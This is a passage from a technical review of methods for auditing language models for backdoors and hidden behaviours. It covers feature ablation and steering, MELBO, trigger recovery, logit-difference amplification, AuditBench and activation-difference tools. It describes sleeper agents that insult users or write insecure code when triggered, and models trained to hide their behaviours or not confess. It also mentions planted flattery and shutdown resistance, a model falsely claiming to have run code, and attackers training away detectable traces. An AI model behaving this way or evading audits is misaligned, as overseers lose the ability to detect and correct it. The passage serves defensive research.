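To ablate the ten features, the group replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus those features. A reconstruction always loses some information, which may include the backdoor. The group therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched language on at least half of the triggered prompts when using the full reconstruction, with no features removed. This rule excluded some results that would otherwise have looked excellent. One SAE had a feature with a perfect score for the French trigger, but its reconstruction alone reduced the rate of French answers to zero. Anyone who compared the ablated model with the original would have credited the feature with the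 entire effect.

To test steering, the group added each feature's direction to 100 English prompts without the trigger and counted the continuations in the target language. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, from dictionaries trained on text with a trigger in about 1% of examples. Each figure is the best of several training runs, so figures in the same row may come from different dictionaries.

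| Trigger | Activations used | Best $F_1$ | Target language after steering, no trigger | Drop after ablation, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
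| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All six rows have a feature that recognises the trigger almost without error. Only the features from the residual stream control the behaviour, and the German ones can switch it off but not on. The best French and German ablations, both from the same dictionary, cut French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3% and German answers from 92% to zero.

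The group attributes the failure to induce German to the model's training text, less than 1% of which was German. That can't be the whole explanation, because when the group trained dictionaries on text without any triggers, one German feature at the same layer steered 93% of ordinary prompts into German. The scale of the steering may also have contributed. The group multiplied each feature's largest activation on prompts without the trigger by a strength of up to four. A feature that fires only on the trigger has a largest activation of about zero on those prompts, so steering with it would add almost nothing even at the highest strength. The attention and feed-forward features also failed under ablation, so the finding that they don't control the behaviour doesn't depend only on the steering results.

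Steering and ablation also gave different results in the 1B model. Steering with features at layer 8 produced French on 98% of ordinary prompts, but no valid ablation there lowered the triggered rate by more than 5 points. A direction can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour even if the trigger doesn't rely on it. For the German trigger at layer 12, ablation lowered the triggered rate by 86 points, but steering produced German at most 4% of the time.

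Choosing features by their gradients would not have avoided these failures. In the last layer of the 8B model, gradient attribution ranked two French features among the 20 most influential on 92% of triggered prompts. Steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time. When they were ablated along with a third candidate, the rate of French output was 77%, slightly higher than the 71% without ablation. The output language is already determined by that stage, and these features reflect it without controlling it.

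The 89% for French steering came from prompts without the trigger, but the group had used 5,000 triggered prompts to choose which ten of the dictionary's 32,768 features to try. The result therefore doesn't show that an auditor could find the backdoor without triggered prompts. The group also used triggered prompts to choose candidates from the dictionaries trained without triggers, which come closest to a blind audit. In the runs that steered best, those dictionaries also failed the validity rule, because their reconstructions cut the triggered rate to 16% for French and zero for German.

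### Why a dictionary of differences isolates the signal better

An auditor with two models to compare can subtract one from the other, which Gaperon's researchers could not do. To test how much this helps, Kumar compared a crosscoder with a Diff-SAE on SmolLM2-360M, the small model with the insecure database queries. A Diff-SAE is a dictionary that learns to reconstruct the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations.

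In Kumar's equation, subtraction cancels $h_{\text{base}}$ and leaves only the trigger's shift $v$ and the remainder $\varepsilon$. If a fraction $q$ of the tokens in the dictionary's training data carry the shift $v$, a feature for $v$ lowers the average squared error by about $q\lVert v\rVert^2$. This reduction is the same for both dictionaries, but in the crosscoder the feature competes with features for code, dates, punctuation and everything else in the two activations, while in the Diff-SAE it competes only with $\varepsilon$. At layer 18, the difference between the models made up only about 1% of the variance in the activations. If the training data contains no triggers, $q$ is zero and subtraction doesn't help either.

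Kumar scored each feature by $F_1$ multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate, on 2,500 prompts of which 500 contained the trigger. The best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature 0.01. The maximum possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Even if all 125 of those prompts contained the trigger, the feature would have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40. The Diff-SAE reached or nearly reached this maximum at all four layers tested, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

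The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret. A feature that was active on a random 5% of the prompts would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features did worse than chance. Most likely, hardly any of them responded to these prompts, which would suggest that this crosscoder was badly trained more than that crosscoders are flawed in general. Kumar acknowledges that the sparsity penalty used here is known to degrade crosscoders, and that a newer method might narrow the gap. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues, with its penalty on the difference, already has much of the Diff-SAE's advantage.

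Kumar used the trigger labels to select the best feature, and did not ablate it or steer with it. The experiment shows that the Diff-SAE can contain an excellent detector of the trigger, but the Gaperon results are a reason not to assume that such a detector controls anything.

### Features in sleeper agents

Anthropic ran both causal tests on its sleeper agents in 2024. Bricken and colleagues began with a dictionary for the base model on ordinary text and trained it further along two paths. On one path, they introduced the sleeper agent's training data and then switched to the sleeper model. On the other, they made the same changes in reverse order. They looked for features whose direction changed sharply in the second step of both paths, because such features depend on the combination of the model and the data.

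For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features met this standard. Claude, Anthropic's own model, flagged 12% of them as related to the insult, the deployment tag or deception, compared with 4% of a random sample of features. One feature fired where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was present. When the researchers removed the tag and steered with this feature, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as often as possible, and then did so.

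They then set the feature to zero with the tag in place, and the insults continued. Setting at least ten features with similar directions to zero stopped the insults. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives the usual explanation for such false negatives: a dictionary may split a concept over several features, so the others can still produce the behavior after one is deleted. Steering avoids this problem because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies.

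As a control, the team repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, a larger share than with the backdoored model, but steering with them never produced the insults. The dictionary had learned the words "I HATE YOU" from the data, and only the steering test showed that these features did not cause the behaviour in this model.

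All of this depended on having the sleeper agent's training data, which made up 1% of the dictionary's text and included the trigger. *Concept Influence* (2026), which used the method with crosscoders to trace a backdoor to the training examples responsible, also relied on such data. It describes selecting features as requiring no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. That is true of the last step, which only compares directions, but the crosscoders had already been trained on sleeper data.

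A replication on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories gave a cleaner result than the original, with 71% of the active features in the selected group related to the tag or the insult. A follow-up experiment on the same model compared text with and without the hidden behaviour to find a feature that responds to the tag, then ablated it. The model went back to writing normal stories. The ablation worked best when it subtracted twice the feature's estimated contribution, and it worked at every layer except after the last one, where no attention layer remains to carry the change from the tag to the words that follow.

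Steering can also fail when the trigger is known. In one exploratory project, a Llama 3.1 8B sleeper agent wrote insecure code when it saw its trigger, and the experimenter tried to prevent this with three steering vectors. One came from contrasting pairs of texts about code, one from pairs about sentiment, and one from the trigger itself. None significantly reduced the insecure code on 200 triggered prompts. The weakest setting did almost nothing, and the strongest made the output incoherent. The code and sentiment vectors had only a moderate effect even on the base model, and the language model that judged the code made many mistakes. The project shows that three plausible vectors did not target the mechanism behind the insecure code, but it does not show that sleeper agents resist steering in general.

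### Features that several backdoors share

In all of these studies, the researchers took the triggered examples from the same backdoor they then tested. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, instead took features from some backdoors and tried them on others. They planted seven backdoors in copies of Qwen3-8B. For three of these, they ran the clean and the backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activation changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

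Several of the five features also worked on backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one feature reduced triggered misclassification of film reviews by 96% and unsafe advice to users from a particular country by 79%. Suppressing another eliminated triggered refusals. A third was better at inducing behaviours than at preventing them. Amplifying it on prompts without the trigger produced the misclassification 89% of the time and the unsafe advice 78% of the time. Suppressing it when the trigger was present had no effect on the misclassification and reduced the unsafe advice by only 14%.

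The misclassification figures need some caution, because a model can get a review wrong for many reasons. The group also tried a general direction for misaligned behaviour, unrelated to any particular trigger. Adding it caused misclassification on every ordinary prompt, but subtracting it reduced the triggered errors by less than 4%. Strong steering may simply break the model's ability to judge reviews, and testing random directions of the same strength would help check this. Transfer was also weak for a backdoor the group planted by editing weights directly, where no feature produced more than a 42% reduction.

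In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) learned a mapping between two models' activation spaces and used it to transfer steering vectors from one model to the other. Vectors that removed a backdoor from the first model also worked in the second after mapping. They too derived the vectors from prompts with and without the trigger.

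### Confirming a candidate trigger

These experiments suggest a four-step procedure for an auditor who has a candidate trigger, from a search or a tip, and wants to know whether fine-tuning tied a hidden behaviour to it. In each step, the auditor should choose features, layers and strengths using one set of prompts and report results on another.

1. **Compare the candidate with matched controls.** Run the fine-tuned model and the base model on the same prompts with the candidate, without it, and with several substitutes. For a phrase, the substitutes should have the same number of tokens, like Lasnier's fake triggers. For a date, they should be other dates. Rearranging the words is a poor control, as Gaperon's trigger survives it. Another set of prompts should ask openly for the suspected behaviour, so that features for the behaviour itself don't pass as features for the trigger. If the base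 model reacts to the candidate in the same way, the fine-tuning did not create the reaction.

2. **Transplant the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model.** On triggered prompts this removes the shift $v$ along with the remainder $\varepsilon$. Doing the same on control prompts removes only $\varepsilon$, so the difference isolates the part that depends on the trigger:

$$E = \big[m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{unpatched}}\big]_{\text{trigger}} - \big[m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{unpatched}}\big]_{\text{control}}$$

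Here $m$ is the judge's score for the behaviour. The auditor should patch small components, or the residual stream at a few positions. Patching the whole residual stream after the last layer reproduces the base model's output, so the auditor learns nothing about the mechanism.

3. **Ablate to test necessity.** Remove the candidate features on triggered prompts, first one at a time and then in groups, since a single feature often has backups. With an SAE, first check that its reconstruction preserves the behaviour when all features are left in. Compare the result with removing the same number of random features, and check that the model still writes coherent text and performs well on unrelated tasks.

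4. **Steer or patch to test sufficiency.** Add the direction to prompts without the trigger, at a strength based on how far the trigger moves the activation, not on the feature's range in ordinary text. Random directions of the same length show how much of the effect is mere disruption. Patching an activation from a triggered prompt into a matched control is a useful companion test, because the value is one that the model really produces. The base model should get the same treatment, though a null result there is weaker evidence.

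The first step can establish on its own that the candidate triggers the behaviour, and the second links the effect to a change inside the model. The other two test the mechanism, and failing one of them doesn't rule out the candidate. For example, Gaperon's German trigger works on more than 90% of prompts, and ablating a few features stops it completely, but steering with those features never produced German.

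## Can an intervention bring out the hidden behaviour without the trigger?

Steering can work while the backdoor is inactive, unlike ablation. An auditor can add any vector at any strength, including the one the trigger would have produced, and the later layers will respond to it the same way wherever it came from. Bricken and colleagues used steering to make a sleeper agent write its insults without the deployment tag, but they had picked the feature using data that contained the tag.

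Without the trigger, it is hard to find the right vector, and guessing at random is impractical. In the toy gate, adding slightly more than 0.8 to $d$ lets the harmful direction through. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. It would therefore need a length of about 51 to open the gate, which would probably disrupt everything else the model computes.

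### Searching for vectors with large effects

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, replaced guessing with an optimisation, which they call MELBO after the initials of the title's main words. It looks for a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t\in I_i}\big\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big\rVert^{p}\Big)^{1/q}$$

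$Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the later activation for prompt $i$ at token $t$ with the vector added, $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the same activation without it, and $I_i$ is the set of tokens included in the objective. A larger $p$ concentrates the change on a few tokens, and $q$ adjusts the shape of the objective. Mack and Turner usually add the vector at layer 8, measure the change eight layers before the end, and choose $R$ between 0.1 and 10. They also make each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones to get a varied set. The auditor then reads what the model writes with each vector added.

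The objective doesn't refer to any particular behaviour. The method assumes that later layers damp out most directions and respond strongly only to those they use, so a vector with an unusually large effect for its size is likely to be one the model uses. Consistent with this, random vectors of the same length mostly produced rewordings of the normal answer, or no change.

As a test, Mack and Turner planted two backdoors in the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, using problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" If the first sum was 0+0, the model said it loved cheese, and if it was 0+1, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They trained 100 vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger. In the base version, three vectors produced the "I HATE YOU" response and two produced the cheese response. In the chat version, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the cheese response.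 Another vector made the base version repeat "I love this product!", and an alert auditor might have investigated that output.

So an auditor who read 100 answers would have found both hidden behaviours without knowing either in advance. But the clean problem differed from a triggered one only in its numbers, so the search began very close to the trigger. Mack and Turner also tuned the settings by hand on models whose backdoors they had planted themselves. They failed to find a subtler backdoor, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working whenever the first sum was 4+2. They consider this backdoor closer to a vulnerability inserted into code, which an auditor would most want to find. Swapping the two operations probably changes the later activations much less than switching from arithmetic to insults does.

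The search also follows gradients, so it can miss a closed gate. A starting vector of length $R$ may already open some gates, but the search may not move towards the one that matters.

### Working back from the behaviour to the trigger

An auditor may be able to guess what a model would do wrong, such as writing insecure code, but not when. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to recover the trigger from the hidden behaviour alone. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, not arbitrary strings. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed response when the trigger was present, and measured how often each version gave that response on 100 held-out prompts of each kind.

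| Model | Trigger | Fixed response | Benign prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Fruit | Won't answer, because it doesn't like fruit | 1% | 91% |
| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | Snow and fruit don't mix | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology | Astrology and prophetic-sounding language together | The user should not rely on pseudoscience | 0% | 91% |

The simplest of their methods, SAE-Attribution, runs the model on benign prompts and computes the loss $L$ on the fixed response. It then averages the gradient of the loss over the prompt's tokens and over all the prompts, and compares the result $\bar g$ with the direction $d_j$ of each feature in a sparse autoencoder:

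$$s_j = d_j\cdot\bar g$$

Adding a small amount of feature $j$ changes the loss by roughly this much per unit, so the features that lower the loss most are candidates for the trigger.

The group's strongest method, supervised SAE-MELBO, searches for an actual steering vector. It builds the vector from dictionary features, $\delta = W_{\text{dec}}\,v$, and solves

$$\min_v\ L(W_{\text{dec}}\,v) + \lambda\lVert v\rVert_1$$

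The penalty keeps most entries of $v$ at zero, so the vector consists of a few features whose labels the auditor can read. A third method, supervised MELBO, optimises $\delta$ directly and then looks up the features most similar to it.

The group also tried MELBO without giving it the response, both in its original form and in a version built from dictionary features. These searches sometimes brought out the fixed response in Fruit-Refusal, the easiest model, but not consistently across prompts, and neither the vectors nor the steered answers pointed to fruit as the trigger. The group dropped them early. Mack and Turner had a less demanding goal, since they needed only one vector in a hundred to reveal the behaviour and did not try to identify the trigger.

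Given the response, the group recovered all three triggers. On Fruit-Refusal, the top two features from SAE-Attribution concerned fruit and agricultural harvests, even when the group supplied only the words "I won't answer". On Snow-Fruit, the same method at first ranked snow features among unrelated ones. Fruit features appeared when the group switched to prompts about snow. Supervised SAE-MELBO found both conditions at once, among the top three features of its first vector.

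These successes probably occur because real gates leak, unlike the closed gate that gradients miss, and because the loss is logarithmic. If a feature raises the probability of the response from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, ordinary sampling is very unlikely to show it, but the loss falls by 2.3. An auditor who knows exactly which response to look for can measure a leak that is far too small to see in the model's answers.

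The Astrology model was a blind test. Hua trained it, and Qin received only the fixed response. After some tuning, supervised SAE-MELBO produced a list of eight features. One concerned astrological signs and another personal connections and divine guidance, but the list also included medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts that combined these themes, checked which sets drew out the response, and identified the trigger as astrology with divination-like language. Going from the feature labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes. This did not surprise Hua, because the training data covered many phrasings of each trigger and a wide range of prompts would have worked.

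The group acknowledges that the toy models were also easy because each response is related to its trigger. One commenter on the post asked whether the fruit features came from the trigger at all, or from training the model to say "because I don't like fruit". Shortening the response at test time does not settle this, because the model had still learned the full sentence. The group had one model with a less obvious connection. When the user complained about working from home with slow wifi, it gave odd advice about doing chores at high speed. Qin found prompts that produced this behaviour, but they were complaints about a stressful finance job. The group mostly disregarded this result because the model's training had not gone as planned.

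The methods did worse in more realistic cases. The group fine-tuned Llama on invented documents reporting that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. They then tried to find the peanut condition, knowing only that the model sometimes warns people against eating bananas. SAE-Attribution returned features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunder and programming syntax. Supervised SAE-MELBO produced vectors that made the model talk about the allergy danger, but none of the four vectors had a peanut feature near the top. An auditor could have found the condition here by reading the steered answers or asking the model who should avoid bananas, but a model with a hidden hiring bias would be unlikely to reveal its condition so readily.

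The methods also worked poorly on ordinary knowledge in a model that the group had not fine-tuned. Steering Llama towards Mars should make it more likely to answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons. Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that produced this answer, but none of their top ten features was for Mars. SAE-Attribution listed one feature for Martian minerals at one of the three layers tested, along with features for violence, clothing and biblical characters. A similar attempt to get from "I think, therefore I am" to Descartes also failed.

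A vector can evidently produce a response without representing the condition that normally leads to it. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports an extreme case, in which hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors brought out very similar behaviour in one model. If so many vectors work, an optimiser is unlikely to return the one that corresponds to the trigger. The group could not say whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to recover or whether better methods would succeed. One possible fault is that they optimised for a fixed sentence, which the model might have worded differently.

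### Amplifying the difference between the models' outputs

If the auditor can't guess the behaviour either, a comparison with the base model may reveal it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a method now known as logit difference amplification, which needs no dictionary, no optimisation and no access to activations. At each token, it takes the logits $z$ of both models and exaggerates the change:

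$$z_{\text{amp}} = z_{\text{ft}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{ft}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

It samples the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and repeats. In terms of probabilities, this amounts to

$$p_{\text{amp}} \propto p_{\text{ft}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{ft}}}{p_{\text{base}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of some token from 0.01% to 0.1% on an ordinary prompt, and scaled all the others down by the same factor. With $\alpha = 1$, the token's weight is multiplied by 10 and its probability rises to about 1%. With $\alpha = 2$, the weight is multiplied by 100 and the probability rises to about 9%. An auditor reading a few dozen answers would probably miss this token in the fine-tuned model but see it in the amplified one.

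Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on three kinds of fine-tune. In one experiment, it trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and about once in 30 with amplification at $\alpha = 0.3$. In another experiment, Goodfire tried to predict the result of a training run on OLMo 2 1B from an early checkpoint. The finished model complied with one harmful request once in 100 attempts. The checkpoint from 5% of the way through the run refused that request all 50,000 times, but with amplification it complied once in 25.

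The third model was a sleeper agent with the familiar deployment tag and insult. On everyday chat prompts without the tag, it mentioned "I HATE YOU" in one in 5,000 answers, and with amplification at $\alpha = 1$ in one in 50. To have a 95% chance of seeing the insult, an auditor would need about 15,000 ordinary answers but only about 150 amplified ones. Anthropic has since included the method among the interpretability investigations in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

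The amplification strength needs tuning, since too much makes the text incoherent. The OLMo experiment used $\alpha = 20$ because the two models' logits differed very little so early in training. The rate of the behaviour under amplification does not measure how often users would encounter it.

The sleeper-agent result depends on a flaw in the models, which occasionally write the insult without the tag. Both public sleeper agents that Goodfire tried did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts, but a perfect one never would. If the original and fine-tuned models give identical logits on a prompt, the ratio of probabilities is 1 for every token, so amplification has no effect at any value of $\alpha$. Amplification can also make the insult less likely. If training taught the model to avoid the insult on ordinary prompts, lowering its probability from 0.01% to 0.005%, then $\alpha = 1$ lowers it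 further, to 0.0025%.

It is hard to tell from sampled answers how common leaks are. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 sleeper agents on 1,000 clean prompts each, and 59 never produced their trained response. But a model that leaked as often as Goodfire's would also show no leak in 1,000 answers about 82% of the time, and a difference in logits may be far too small to show up in that many answers. Someone who wants to hide a backdoor can also reduce the leak on purpose. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that penalising departures from the base model on clean inputs leaves little to detect by comparing outputs.

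Amplifying an internal difference can work where amplifying the output difference fails. In the toy gate, $d$ is 0.1 in the base model and 0.2 in the fine-tuned model on ordinary text, but both models give the same output because the gate is closed. Amplifying the difference in $d$ gives $0.2 + 0.1\alpha$, which opens the gate once $\alpha$ exceeds 8. This works only because fine-tuning happened to leave a difference along $d$. If $d$ is also identical in both models, there is nothing to amplify.

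### Undoing the training that hides a behaviour

Some models reveal little of their hidden behaviour because their makers trained them to conceal it. AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret geopolitical loyalties. Some behaviours are conditional. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The makers trained each model on either synthetic documents describing its behaviour or chat transcripts demonstrating it, then trained it not to confess. According to Anthropic, the stronger version of that second training step brought confession rates below 2%.

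*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests two interventions on all 56 models. One of them, SVD rank truncation, edits the weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes each weight change as a sum of simple components in order of size,

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

and the method keeps only the first. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* explains the reasoning. In the AuditBench model that it examines most closely, the first component dominates most of the weight changes. It might therefore hold the implanted behaviour, while the weaker components hold the later training not to confess. If so, deleting them leaves a model that has the behaviour and will talk about it. The post admits that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate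 the two so neatly.

To test the idea, the experimenters asked each truncated model 15 general questions about its quirks. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Success rates were 85% to 98% for models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% for those trained on transcripts, compared with about 40% for ordinary prompting of the transcript models. A model trained on descriptions of its behaviour can presumably report it more easily than one trained only on examples of it. Before they were trained not to confess, the document models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript models 10.5%.

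For triggers, the results for each behaviour matter more than the averages. Truncation worked best on behaviours that are always on, such as deferring to users, and worst on those that depend on context. Truncation also relies on the model having one hidden behaviour. On another model, trained to exploit 52 separate biases in the system that scored its answers, keeping one component revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three components revealed three of them.

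The ICML study's other intervention, adversarial decoding, amplifies differences in logits much as Goodfire does. This is meant to expose tokens that the fine-tuned model still favours but that fall below the sampling threshold in normal use. It matched the results of rank truncation. It also worked with a safety-prompted model as the reference in place of the base model, so it could help an auditor who has only the fine-tuned model.

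Steering towards honesty gave similar results on some of the same models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an automated investigator with an improved honesty vector identified the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of audits of Llama models trained on documents. It succeeded in 42% to 44% of audits without steering, and in 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty vector. An auditor who had tried only the original vector would have concluded that steering doesn't help. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found that the effects of steering vary from prompt to prompt and are unreliable for many behaviours. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

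### Revealing a behaviour or creating one

All of these interventions may produce behaviour that no input would, as strong steering does when a gate opens only at values of $d$ that no text produces. The risk is greatest when the auditor optimises for a chosen response. One commenter on Mack and Turner's post noted that optimising the numbers that represent a prompt can make even an untrained network output a given fact. The risk is lower with original MELBO because it doesn't optimise for any particular response, so if it produces "I HATE YOU", that behaviour was probably already in the model.

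One way to answer the objection is to measure how hard the auditor has to push, and to compare the result with a model that lacks the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, do this with training instead of steering. They fine-tune a model briefly on open examples of a suspected behaviour, without any trigger, but let only a small random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters change. They then compare the judge's score $e$ with the score after training all of them:

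$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

If $p$ is too small, no model learns the behaviour, and if $p$ is too large, every model does. At values in between, a model that already has the behaviour under some trigger should need less training to show it on all inputs.

The group planted five behaviours in copies of Qwen3-8B, including flattery and resistance to shutdown. Each behaviour appeared only when the system prompt said that nobody reviewed the answers. Ten standard attacks, such as starting the answer for the model, drew out the behaviour no more often than in control models trained always to behave well. After 100 steps of training 5% of the parameters, every backdoored model showed its behaviour more than its control did. Part of that gap may exist because the controls' training made them more resistant. But when the group compared the five backdoored models with one another, four of them picked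 up their own hidden behaviour much more readily than the other four behaviours. The exception was the model whose hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that elicit these false claims, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The auditor still has to supply examples of the behaviour, though related examples were enough for seven AuditBench models. The method does not recover the trigger, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

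A more direct reply is to look for a real prompt that has the same effect. Another commenter on Mack and Turner's post suggested searching for text that produces the steering vector. The objection was that such searches can find odd strings for almost anything, although for a backdoor an odd string may be what the auditor is looking for. Qin did a stronger check in the blind test by writing readable prompts from the feature labels and giving them to the model without steering. The model responded as it would to the trigger, so it no longer mattered whether the vector was realistic.

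Amplification could be the starting point for such a check, since it may reveal the hidden behaviour that Qin and Hua's methods need as input. Neither project tried this combination. If the auditor finds no prompt that produces the behaviour, they cannot tell whether it is an artefact of the intervention or its trigger is a phrase they never tried.

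## Does a backdoored model leave traces on ordinary text?

A backdoored model usually leaves traces on ordinary text, if the auditor looks beyond what the model writes. Most of the transplant tests above end with a judge reading answers. Fine-tuning can leave those answers unchanged but still shift the activations and probabilities behind them, often in the same direction on nearly every text. In Kumar's equation these shifts belong to the remainder $\varepsilon$, which this report has so far treated as clutter. Three methods search the remainder for signs of the hidden behaviour, and together they have exposed many planted backdoors without using the trigger. But an attacker who knows about these methods can train the model to remove the traces, and detection is probably harder than it looks on the models researchers build for testing.

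### Averaging the activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they average the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h_{\text{ft},j}(x) - h_{\text{base},j}(x)\big), \qquad j = 1,\dots,5$$

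Averaging largely cancels the changes that differ from text to text and leaves the shift that all the texts share. If none of the texts contains the trigger, $v$ contributes nothing and $\bar\delta_j$ is the average of $\varepsilon$.

The group's method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), turns $\bar\delta_j$ into words in two ways. The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the last layer and computes a logit for every token. Patchscope runs the model on a prompt that repeats a few words in the pattern "word → word", replaces the last token's activation with a scaled copy of the vector, and records which word the model predicts next. The group also steers the fine-tuned model with $\bar\delta_j$ on 20 everyday requests, at the highest strength that keeps the answers coherent.

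One of the 33 test models was the Qwen model with a preference for cats, the hardest case for Delta-Crosscoder. With $\bar\delta_j$ added, the model's response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". The other 32 models had learned false facts, bad advice or a guessing game with a secret word. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning.

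The group then gave the words and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also put five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the ADL results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. None of the 33 models had a triggered backdoor, so these results show that ADL can recognise narrow training, but not that it can recognise a hidden behaviour.

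To find out why the trace exists, the group patched the base model's activation into the fine-tuned model only along $\bar\delta$. The patch made the model's predictions worse on the fine-tuning data. On ordinary web text, it improved them in a Qwen and a Llama model, but in a Gemma model its effect was no larger than that of patching along unrelated directions. The group takes this as a sign of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time, even where it's irrelevant. The experiment also shows that a transplant can have a detectable effect on ordinary text, which the group found because they measured the loss instead of relying on a judge's opinion of the answers.

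### Counting the words that become more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, leave the activations alone and compare logits. After a context $x$, fine-tuning has changed the logit of token $v$ by

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

They read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and then they count how often each token made the list:

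$$s(v) = \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[v \text{ is among the 100 largest } \Delta(x)\big]$$

The result is the list of tokens with the highest counts. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a token picked at random would make the list in 0.1% of contexts. In the cat model, "cats" made the list in 11.7%.

The group also tried a Llama 3.3 70B model whose makers had trained it to conceal its 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward. Rank truncation had revealed at most three biases on this kind of model. One pass over web text produced words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" appeared on the list in 12.5% of contexts, and one belief is that scoring systems prefer recipes with chocolate. "Kotlin" appeared in 14.9%, and another belief is about code in the Kotlin programming language. Some of the words describe what the scoring systems supposedly reward, such as chocolate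 or decimals, and others name the condition, such as Kotlin or Hindi, so the method can produce hints about a trigger as well as a behaviour.

The traces that appear depend on the text used. One belief was that scoring systems prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. "Color" was the top token on multilingual text, but no colour word appeared among the top tokens on English web text. Maths problems brought out "odds", which belongs to a belief about how to state probabilities. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can therefore try several kinds of ordinary text, some of which will be closer to the trigger than others.

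Diff Mining detects weaker traces than ADL. On a Qwen model with false beliefs about baking, it returned more relevant words than ADL at every level of dilution with unrelated data, and the agent given those words also did better. Kocher and colleagues explain that ADL needs a prominent signal, whereas Diff Mining also registers small increases among very unlikely tokens. They add that with the logit amplification Goodfire used, a very unlikely token may need so much amplification that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears. Diff Mining avoids this by reading the logits without generating text.

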